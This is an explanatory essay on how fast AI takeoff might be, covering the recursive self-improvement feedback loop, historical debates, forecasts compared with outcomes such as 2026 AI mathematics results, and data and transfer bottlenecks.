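# What would have to be true for AI takeoff to stay slow

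## What does "slow takeoff" mean, and which feedback loop is in dispute?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level general ability to far beyond it. Estimates of its length range from hours to decades. Much of the disagreement is about a possible feedback loop in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Here, a slow takeoff means one that lasts many years because progress does not keep speeding itself up, and a fast takeoff means one that lasts about a year or less. People have argued about this loop since 1965, long before they could test it on a machine.

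### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a neural network, in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers, predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text while an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. The remaining error is called the "loss". Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the patterns of output that led to success. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics to a version of this method that uses tasks whose answers a program can grade without a human. A field where such checking is easy and reliable is called a verifiable domain.

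Before a large training run, researchers test changes to the data, the network's design or the training procedure, mostly on a smaller scale, and keep what helps. These experiments take most of the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%. Both use specialised chips, which laboratories also need for inference, or running finished models, now including models that work as research assistants.

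A laboratory can get a better model from more chips, more or better data, or better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency rises when it takes less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

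The loop closes when AI does some of the work behind that fall:

better model → more AI research done → better algorithms → better model from the same chips → still more AI research done

Whether this gains speed depends on how strongly each step drives the next. Economists express such strengths as elasticities: the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three of them and get a condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration:

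$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here *r* is the return to research, roughly the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. The next term is how strongly research effort (*R*) responds to AI capability (*C*), and the last is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency (*A*). If the product exceeds 1, efficiency grows at a rising rate even with no new researchers or chips. If it equals 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate. If it is below 1, efficiency still grows, but ever more slowly unless researchers or chips are added. A software intelligence explosion is this kind of acceleration, driven by better algorithms and data alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

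In a wider loop, capable models earn revenue or attract investors, and the laboratory buys more chips and uses them to build more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economy-wide version of this loop to run more slowly than the software loop, which is why most of the dispute over speed has been about software.

### From Good's argument to the quarrel over speed

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of this feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

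That last step needs a premise that Good left out. Suppose each machine designs a better successor, but the gains halve every time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% better than the original. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a possible premise in 2010. His "proportionality thesis" is that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Even that may not be enough, because the next design may also be harder to find. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated how much machines gain by using their intelligence to improve themselves as the central open problem, and it still is.

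The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this point in blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. In his December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued that a process good at improving other processes should either stall or explode ("FOOM") once turned on itself, and that progress at anything like a human pace was very unlikely. Hanson expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution, with many parties contributing separate inventions and skills, and no single project leaving the rest behind. Calling this view "gradual" can mislead, because Hanson suggested in a 2008 article, which Cunningham quotes, that the world economy might come to double every week to every month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed more sharply about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others.

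Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Scott Alexander's account of a later exchange, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gives the core of the argument, which is that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, and will already change the world. Yudkowsky replied that only a modest amount of evolution separates human brains from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting chimps for technology, whereas companies will select AI for usefulness at every stage, so there should be no comparable leap. Yudkowsky granted some of this but maintained that a small change in design had still produced an enormous gain in ability, and that AI developers might stumble on a similar change. Neither man was certain, and Christiano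 put about a one-in-three chance on a fast takeoff.

Events up to 2026 fit Christiano's ordering. Cunningham and colleagues find that AI contributes meaningfully to AI research, but their rough calculation puts the feedback loop below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. A sudden jump can also have unimpressive precursors, so this is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it appears.

### One timeline, several verdicts

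The people in these disputes did not always measure the same period. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines takeoff as the period from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group, lists the book's categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days).

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a takeoff that is slow by this definition would be the fastest global boom in history.

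Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find the switch profitable and could complete it within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run the AI copies that would replace the workers. Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A more important difference from Bostrom's definition is that Davidson's takeoff ends at about human level, where Bostrom's begins.

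An invented history shows how far the labels can drift apart.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2030 | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks |
| 2032 to 2036 | World output doubles over four years |
| January 2038 | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, at about the level of human professionals |
| October 2038 | AI is far beyond human level |
| 2040 | World output doubles within the year |

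This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, since the four-year doubling finished well before the one-year doubling. It took eight years by Davidson's measure, and it is moderate in Bostrom's categories. It is fast in the sense used here, because AI went from human level to far beyond it in nine months.

AI can also improve slowly and still produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Suppose AI reaches human level in 2035 and needs fifteen more years to get far beyond it, while strict laws keep it out of most workplaces. The laws lapse in 2050 and output doubles within a year, which the test counts as a fast takeoff.

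### Capability and economic effect

Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, separates "capabilities takeoff", the speed at which AI improves, from "impact takeoff", the speed at which its effect on some part of the world grows. Davidson weakly expected the economic effect to lag behind capabilities if developers could align AI, meaning make it reliably act as intended. New technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and firms facing replacement will resist AI, and people may be wary of handing decisions to machines even when the machines are safe. But he also thought the lag could end abruptly if a laboratory kept its best models for its own research, then released superhuman ones all at once.

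*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a large expert survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Differences in wording can move such answers by ten to fifteen years, so both dates should be treated with caution, but that is far less than the 69-year gap between them. The paper also finds that people with similar training, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definitions.

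The economic lag matters less to the feedback loop than it might seem. AI research is a small industry whose firms build the tools they would be adopting, and Davidson expected AI's effect there to keep fairly close pace with its capability. The absence of a large effect on the wider economy is therefore poor evidence that the loop isn't operating.

### What "recursive self-improvement" refers to

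The phrase goes back to Yudkowsky, who meant a "seed AI" that understands and modifies itself. Current authors mostly use it differently, and they disagree on its meaning. In a note for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham sort the definitions by how much they require. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply the term to any feedback from AI into better AI. Nathan Lambert requires growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. Cunningham reports that Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, which requires that full autonomy, from a "prosaic" one, which is a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI laboratories.

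"Recursive self-improvement" has several meanings, so one person can say it has begun and another that it is years away without disagreeing about any fact. The loosest meaning is too broad to be of much use, since engineers have long used computers to design computers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a more useful test, which requires each system to help build a successor that is itself better at making improvements. The next gain of similar size must then take less work, or the same resources must produce a bigger gain, and this must keep happening from one system to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop does not require one program rewriting its own code. People, AI agents, automated graders and data centres can form it together, provided that anyone using the term specifies what the people still do.

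Here the term is used broadly to mean AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more. This process can still involve humans, and it need not accelerate. Even full automation of research would not determine how fast AI improves, because the problems may get harder faster than the automated researchers get smarter.

### Where the loop could fail or drag

Six conditions could keep takeoff slow. They differ a good deal in how much each could do alone.

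1. AI's abilities do not spread beyond certain domains. Cunningham and colleagues model a "narrow" capability that improves algorithms and a "broad" one that matters to the wider economy, and show that the narrow one can accelerate while the broad one does not. This would suffice alone for as long as it lasted, because takeoff concerns general ability. It is fragile if AI research lies inside the mastered domains, since the narrow loop might then discover a way of learning that removes the barrier.

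2. AI cannot do some necessary part of AI research. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and each project has to wait for them, research can go at most ten times faster. That is a real ceiling, but it would still squeeze ten years into one. The condition suffices alone only if the human share is large and stays large after AI reaches roughly human level in other respects. Otherwise it mainly postpones the start of takeoff.

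3. Improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. In the formula, the product falls below 1. This alone rules out a sustained software intelligence explosion. It does not rule out a burst. With *r* at one half, a hundredfold jump in research effort would still leave algorithms, in the long run, ten times more efficient than they would otherwise have been, before counting any further feedback.

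4. Computing power is scarce. The crucial quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers' labour can replace chips. If it is low, a million AI researchers will queue for the same experiments. The condition suffices alone if substitution stays hard, the supply of chips grows slowly, and better algorithms do not make the experiments themselves much cheaper.

5. Each turn of the loop takes a long time. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and shows that growth cannot head for infinity at a finite date unless generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A fixed minimum still permits very fast growth. Ten six-month turns take five years, but if two turns are enough, takeoff is over in one. Waiting times therefore need help from modest gains per turn, unless the wait itself runs to years.

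6. Governments or developers deliberately hold back. This would suffice alone if it bound everyone able to run the loop and lasted for years. Restraint by some developers buys time only to the extent that the others are behind or face one of the other obstacles.

Because the strengths multiply, partial obstacles can together slow progress even when none would do so alone. If *r* is 1.3 and a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by 1%, the product is 1.3 and progress accelerates. If the tasks that AI cannot do reduce the rise in research effort to 0.85%, the product is still about 1.1. If a shortage of chips for experiments reduces it further, to 0.7%, the product falls to 0.91 and progress begins to slow. Either obstacle alone would have left the product above 1.

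These strengths also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one component of training until the components it cannot improve use most of the computing. If two necessary steps use equal amounts of computing and AI makes one of them need almost none, overall efficiency only doubles. An obstacle can also disappear, for instance when AI learns the missing skill.

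A slow takeoff also depends on the feedback loop between revenue and chips. As improvements became harder to find, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow, but rising revenue could keep paying for more chips. If no one restrains AI development and AI has no lasting gap in its abilities, the most plausible way for takeoff to last many years is for software research to have diminishing returns, the initial burst of progress to be small, and chip production to grow too slowly to compensate.

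## How far has narrow AI outrun expectations?

Arguments for a slow takeoff usually include a prediction that some skill will stay beyond AI for a long time. People have made many such predictions publicly, with dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check them. AI has mostly succeeded earlier than predicted on tasks where an answer key or a computer can check the work, and decades earlier in mathematics, but it has often taken longer than predicted on physical tasks.

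### Forecasts and outcomes

The largest sets of dated forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports predictions collected in 2016 that AI would outperform people at translation by 2024, at high-school essays by 2026, at driving trucks by 2027 and at writing a bestselling book by 2049. The date for translation looks about right. The essay milestone came earlier than predicted. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks New York City's schools had blocked it on their networks.

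*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, gave earlier dates for many specific milestones than the 2016 survey, though the dates for human-level AI barely moved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. As a group, they gave AI even odds of proving theorems worthy of top journals within 22 years. They gave it 27 years, or until about 2050, for even odds of solving a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems (each carries a $1 million prize), but AI solved such a problem in three years.

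The wording of a question can double the number of years that respondents forecast in surveys like these. But even if it did so for the Millennium problems, halving the forecast number of years would still give a date ten years too late.

Forecasters with money at stake did little better. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a prize contest to predict AI scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests. One was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% only in 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% by the 2022 deadline. Steinhardt's follow-up post, *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), reports that AI also beat the forecasts on a broad exam of academic knowledge and on recognising actions in video. It fell short of the forecast on the fourth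 benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures. Steinhardt chose all four benchmarks a year ahead, so this small contest is a fairer sample than a list of AI successes compiled afterwards.

AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school mathematicians, was a milder surprise. In early 2022 Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Events with an 8% chance do sometimes happen, so this result is only modest evidence that Christiano's expectations were too low. In early 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told the research group Epoch AI that basically every frontier model had reached gold on the latest IMO.

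People who build the tests have sometimes forecast better. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, about 2,500 expert-written questions with definite answers, and reported a best score of 8%. They thought a score above 50% was plausible by the end of that year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools in November 2025, and a year later Anthropic reported 74.2% with tools for Claude Fable 5.2. Comparing these scores with the initial 8% somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because tools help and the organisers had screened out questions that the leading models of 2024 could already answer.

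Driverless cars, by contrast, have fallen short of expectations. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in one city, with an employee in the car to monitor the drive. By then its competitor Waymo was running cars without drivers in several US cities, though they provided a tiny share of all trips.

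Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or possibly ten. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US programmes were offering a record number of radiology training places. Hinton was less wrong about how well AI would read scans than about whether hospitals would still need radiologists. Some AI systems could match radiologists on selected images, but they often did worse in ordinary hospitals, and radiologists spend much of their day on other work.

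| Forecast | Who and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at high-school essays by 2026 | AI researchers, 2016 | AI essays were common in schools by early 2023 |
| 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | 50.3% |
| 8% chance, or at least 16%, of IMO gold by 2025 | Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2022 | Gold-level scores in July 2025 |
| Even odds on a problem of Millennium Prize standard by about 2050 | AI researchers, 2023 | Solved in September 2026 |
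| Above 50% on Humanity's Last Exam plausible by end of 2025 | The exam's makers, January 2025 | 37.5% without tools in November 2025; 74.2% with tools in November 2026 |
| A million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Musk, 2019 | A small service from 2025 |
| AI reads scans better than radiologists by 2021, or possibly 2026 | Hinton, 2016 | Mixed results in hospitals; record US training places in 2025 |

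### The mathematics of 2026

In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (September 2026) wrote that AI systems were resolving major open questions on their own, though three years earlier they could not reliably add two numbers.

That month OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite values. The solution took 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers by the same model, covering 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. For 42% there was also a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew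 three proofs and repaired 14 others. The average result used about three hours of the computing that a ChatGPT Pro subscriber can buy, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost $100 to $1,000.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He gave most of the credit to Claude. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library of proofs declared "full confidence" in the result. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won’t Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao had thought that even the best teams of humans and AI would not make a genuine advance on the problem before 2050.

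Success on a few famous theorems could be luck. Measuring the wider change requires choosing problems by a rule that ignores whether AI has solved them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

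An older estimate helps to show how unusual this is. Before the AI results, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* put the half-life of a notable conjecture at about 100 years, meaning that half of any group would still be open a century later. At that rate, the share that falls in six months is

$$1 - 2^{-0.5/100} \approx 0.35\%$$

or about a third of one problem in a hundred. The actual count was some ninety times higher. The two lists differ and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own, so the multiple is rough, but no reasonable correction would bring it anywhere near one.

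djbinder found no sign that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim. Some sceptics had suspected it was, since a machine can try enormous numbers of candidates. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a quarter of human results over the past decade and a fifth of AI's. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in OpenAI's October release, 78 of 372.

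Ranking problems by mentions favours those with a large literature, which gives a model more to work from, and developers are also keener to try famous problems. But a list ranked differently gives a similar result. For ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compared problems in pairs and judged which mattered more. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs for 90 of those 500 in OpenAI's October papers.

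Some forecasts have been too optimistic even for narrow AI. In August 2026 the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki suggested that AI would settle about 99% of current questions and solve at least a million problems by the end of the year. By early December the published results fell far short of that.

### Did discovery speed up elsewhere?

Factoring large numbers is another task whose results are easy to check, since anyone can multiply the factors back together. The widely used RSA encryption system relies on factoring being hard, and cryptographers track how hard it is with a set of public challenge numbers. The record rose from 768 bits in 2009 to 829 in 2020 and stayed there until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits with its coding agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 with Claude. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896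 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) explains that the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used machines that would otherwise have stood idle. The agents did laborious engineering that specialists could have done but hadn't. Some of the jump was also overdue, because hardware had improved for six years without a new record.

A month before those records, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR asked whether discovery as a whole was speeding up. For their note *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, they used AI agents to collect public records from several fields and analyze them for a change in slope around January 2026. They warn that mistakes probably remain.

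Software vulnerabilities showed the sharpest change. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. The Firefox browser's count rose from 210 to 342, and Microsoft's rate was about two and a half times its 2025 level. Most of the extra OpenSSL flaws were linked to AI, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's carried any AI label, so AI's share of Microsoft's increase is unclear. The new flaws seem to matter less on average. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more disclosed vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited, although exploitation can lag disclosure by months.

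Cunningham and Rush found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint archive roughly doubled between January and July, which shows that mathematicians were writing more but not necessarily discovering more. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) had found in June that papers on the same archive contained no more theorems, figures or tables than before, and that growth was fastest in AI itself. Too few problems on famous lists had been solved to show a trend. Most of the 32 resolutions that djbinder counted probably came after METR's note, since the largest batch of AI proofs appeared in October.

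The third group of records covered optimisation, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven series. The series tracked the time needed to train a small language model and a small image classifier, text compression, two measures of progress on a standard kind of planning problem, the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware, and the theory of matrix multiplication. Stockfish had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 and kept to that pace. AI had contributed to the two training records, but its contributions were unremarkable by past standards.

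One of the seven has since advanced much faster than before. The time needed to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers grows in proportion to *n* raised to some exponent, and mathematicians had lowered the best proved value of that exponent by only 0.0024 since 2010, to about 2.371. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the October papers lowered it to 2.25. That reduction is roughly fifty times the total from the previous decade and a half. No one has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. The result advanced mathematics more than engineering, which fits the pattern that METR described.

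Cunningham and Rush suggest several reasons for the differences between fields. People may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities, some problems may suit language models better, or the data may be too poor to show a change. Secrecy is another possibility, and it matters most for takeoff. Companies have good reason to hide better ways of training AI, and METR's public series would not show an unexpected speed-up inside their laboratories.

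### Successes are easier to see

Counting only the famous successes would make AI look more capable than it is. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, repeated the company's figure of about $2,000 in computing to find all ten. But Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, mentioned that the company had also tried problems without success, and a commenter at Understanding AI guessed that at most 1% to 5% of attempts had worked. The same commenter pointed to Epoch AI's fixed list of 50 unsolved problems, of which AI had solved three.

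For the October release, OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had posed. The 372 came from about 4,000, a success rate of 9%, or about 6% if only full solutions count. It did not publish the list of failures, so outsiders can't tell whether the model missed mostly the hardest problems or whole areas of mathematics. Even a 6% success rate at a few hours per problem is extraordinary, but it doesn't mean the model can solve any problem it is given.

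Counts of solved problems can also mislead. In late November a website called Left to Solve let volunteers use their AI agents to attempt open problems, and it soon listed 2,616 as solved. Many were minor questions about number sequences, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, and in some cases the agent had correctly proved a statement that someone had mistranslated from the original problem.

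Timing also biases the comparison. In 2026, a forecast that AI will do something by 2050 can already have proved too slow, but not yet too fast. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to be able to wire a new house in about 17 years. If it takes 40, nobody will know that the forecast was too fast until the 2040s. Comparisons made today will therefore make long-range forecasters look more cautious than they were. Forecasts that have come due, such as Steinhardt's four benchmarks and Musk's robotaxis, don't have this problem, and some were too slow while others were too fast.

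None of this explains away the results in mathematics. djbinder's rule for ranking problems did not depend on which ones AI had solved, and the change was far too large to be a selection effect. Forecasters badly underestimated AI in verifiable domains, where developers can train a model on its own successes. An argument for slow takeoff now deserves little weight if it assumes that AI will need decades to master a skill of that kind.

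Success in narrow domains does not by itself lead to self-improvement. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not train the next model, and AI research includes work that no program can grade in an afternoon. METR's flat series are a reason for caution even about the work that a program can grade that quickly. Chess strength, compression and training speed are about as easy to measure as anything in computing, and in August 2026 AI had not visibly changed the public trend for any of them.

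## Does superhuman performance in one domain carry over to others?

Most of AI's large successes in 2026 came in fields where a machine can check the answer. Whether they bring a fast takeoff closer depends on transfer, meaning how much skill gained on one kind of task improves performance on another. If transfer is weak, AI could be superhuman at proofs and mediocre at management, medicine or scientific judgement for years. Skill probably transfers less in current models than their test scores suggest, but that would keep takeoff slow only if AI research needs abilities that training with an automatic checker can't supply.

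### Training with an automatic checker

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at repairing faulty programs. The training system gives the model one faulty program and collects 16 attempts at a repair. A checker runs each attempt through a set of tests and scores it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In one common version of reinforcement learning, the system then compares each score with the average:

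$$A_i = s_i - \bar{s}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of attempt *i* and $\bar{s}$ is the average of all 16. If four attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so *A* is 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. The system adjusts the model in proportion to *A*, making the successful outputs more likely and the failed ones less likely, then moves on to the next program. No human has to demonstrate a repair. But if all 16 attempts fail, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing, so the developer needs many tasks at which the model sometimes succeeds.

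Chess suits reinforcement learning almost perfectly, because the rules settle who won and a program can play itself as often as the hardware allows. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered the game in four hours of self-play, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Formal proof also suits it, since Lean accepts or rejects every step. Programming suits it only partly, because a program can pass all its tests and still be unreadable or do something the customer never wanted. Coding agents have had their biggest successes on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to verify, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

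Training a model against a flawed grader reinforces flawed work. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, writes in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that human software maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that an automatic grader had accepted. If a developer trained a model against that grader, almost half of the rewarded fixes would be ones that maintainers don't want.

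Even perfect feedback is of little use if it comes too late. A checker that takes one second can judge 86,400 attempts a day. Choosing a research programme might take a year to judge, and the single result wouldn't show which of a thousand decisions mattered. Practice in the real world can also hurt people. Transformer cites a case study by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in which self-driving cars took decades to develop, while AlphaZero took hours, because safety and practical constraints limited the speed of each round of learning.

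### Why skill might stay narrow

The futurist Ramez Naam argued for a lasting gap in a 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion. He expects narrow superintelligence in verifiable domains where machines can also generate unlimited training data without waiting for people or the physical world. He thinks it already exists in games and is arriving in the most formal parts of mathematics, but he doesn't expect superhuman judgement to come with it. Even the best models need far more training data than people do, struggle to learn reliably from continuing experience, and fail at some tasks that people find easy.

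Those are weaknesses of current models, and predicting that they will last requires a theory of intelligence. Robin Hanson gave one in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, before large language models existed in their present form. He described intelligence as a large stock of tools, none of them fully general. Most innovation consists of many small improvements, and he saw no reason for intelligence to be different. He recalled that researchers in the 1960s thought a machine that could play chess could do anything, because they had not grasped how many kinds of task there are. He thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, but said that a single innovation with a large effect on a system's performance could change his view.

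Large language models look like such an innovation. By learning to predict text from the web, one network acquired translation, summarising and many other language skills that had previously needed separate systems. This is compatible with Hanson's theory, because the text already contained thousands of skills that people had written down, and the network may have absorbed many of them without acquiring anything general. It is harder to reconcile with his timetable, because a network can quickly absorb recorded skills that would take a century to build by hand.

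Even if Hanson is right about intelligence, separate skills could add up to a fast takeoff. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a growing collection of specialised AI services that would eventually cover nearly every task without one general agent in charge. It also distinguishes learning from competence, since a system can be very good at a task without being able to learn a new one. But the services would include AI research, and Drexler called the automation of research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. Specialisation slows AI-driven improvement of AI only if some service that the research needs is missing.

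### The data bottleneck

A service may be missing because nobody has the data to train it. In mathematics, AI can make its own data. It generates many problems and solutions, a checker throws out the wrong ones, and the next model trains on the rest. This works because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. In July 2026, Transformer, a publication that covers AI, described why sceptics doubt that this method will work elsewhere. They argue that current models don't understand messy real-world work well enough to generate realistic examples of it, and that models need such examples to learn to understand it.

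People need much less data than AI systems to learn a skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice. According to Transformer, AI will probably need new paradigms to match people's sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gets from a given amount of data. People also keep learning at work. A standard language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it retains what it learns during a job only as long as that remains in its notes or context.

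Reed argues that better sample efficiency won't help where there is no data at all. People have written a lot about how to raise money for a company or negotiate with an armed group, but they have left few step-by-step records of doing it. Code is an exception because the work itself is text. Reed says Claude can write convincing strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. He compares current training to teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary without showing it any games.

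Developers are buying the practice their models lack one task at a time. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, describes each one as a week's work by one engineer to fix a single observed failure. AI companies' spending on outside data has reached billions of dollars a year. If skill transferred easily between tasks, they would have less reason to spend so much on separate ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, since extra practice could be worth buying even if it transfers well.

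Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that this confuses a trained network with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered each game. Today's language models use a design that engineers developed for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory. Automated researchers would therefore need to find only one efficient way of learning. They could develop it on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or a government's outdated computer system, before trying it on ordinary jobs.

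The data for those jobs would then be fairly quick to collect. If 1,000 people in an occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

These examples are weaker than they look. Chess and Go both have exact rules and an undisputed winner, so AlphaZero shows only that a learning method can carry over between two verifiable domains. The language-model design carried over to images and sound, but it needed a lot of new data for each. Human learning is the best example, but evolution tested it on an enormous variety of real-world problems. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could recognise a better way of learning without a similar variety of problems to test it on.

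Reed's argument has a gap, though. People start most jobs without a full record of how to do them, and get the data by working. If an AI learned as efficiently as a person, it could do the same, provided someone let it. Narayanan, in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, accepts that AI can learn to handle unusual cases but thinks much of this learning must happen inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can go. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, asks in the same conversation whether better transfer from domains with plentiful data would remove that limit. On this point, the two sides disagree mostly about timing. Reed told Transformer that many small frictions would stretch a takeoff by several years. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion.

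Forethought expects two delays. AI learned current research methods from millions of human explanations and examples, but it will have none for the methods it invents, so it may be worse at using them at first. And once AI is better than the best human experts, it can no longer improve by copying them and must construct better examples itself. Both would lengthen every turn of the loop by about the same proportion. If three turns would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, adding half to each gives 18, 9 and 4.5. The total rises from 21 months to 31.5, but each turn still takes half as long as the one before.

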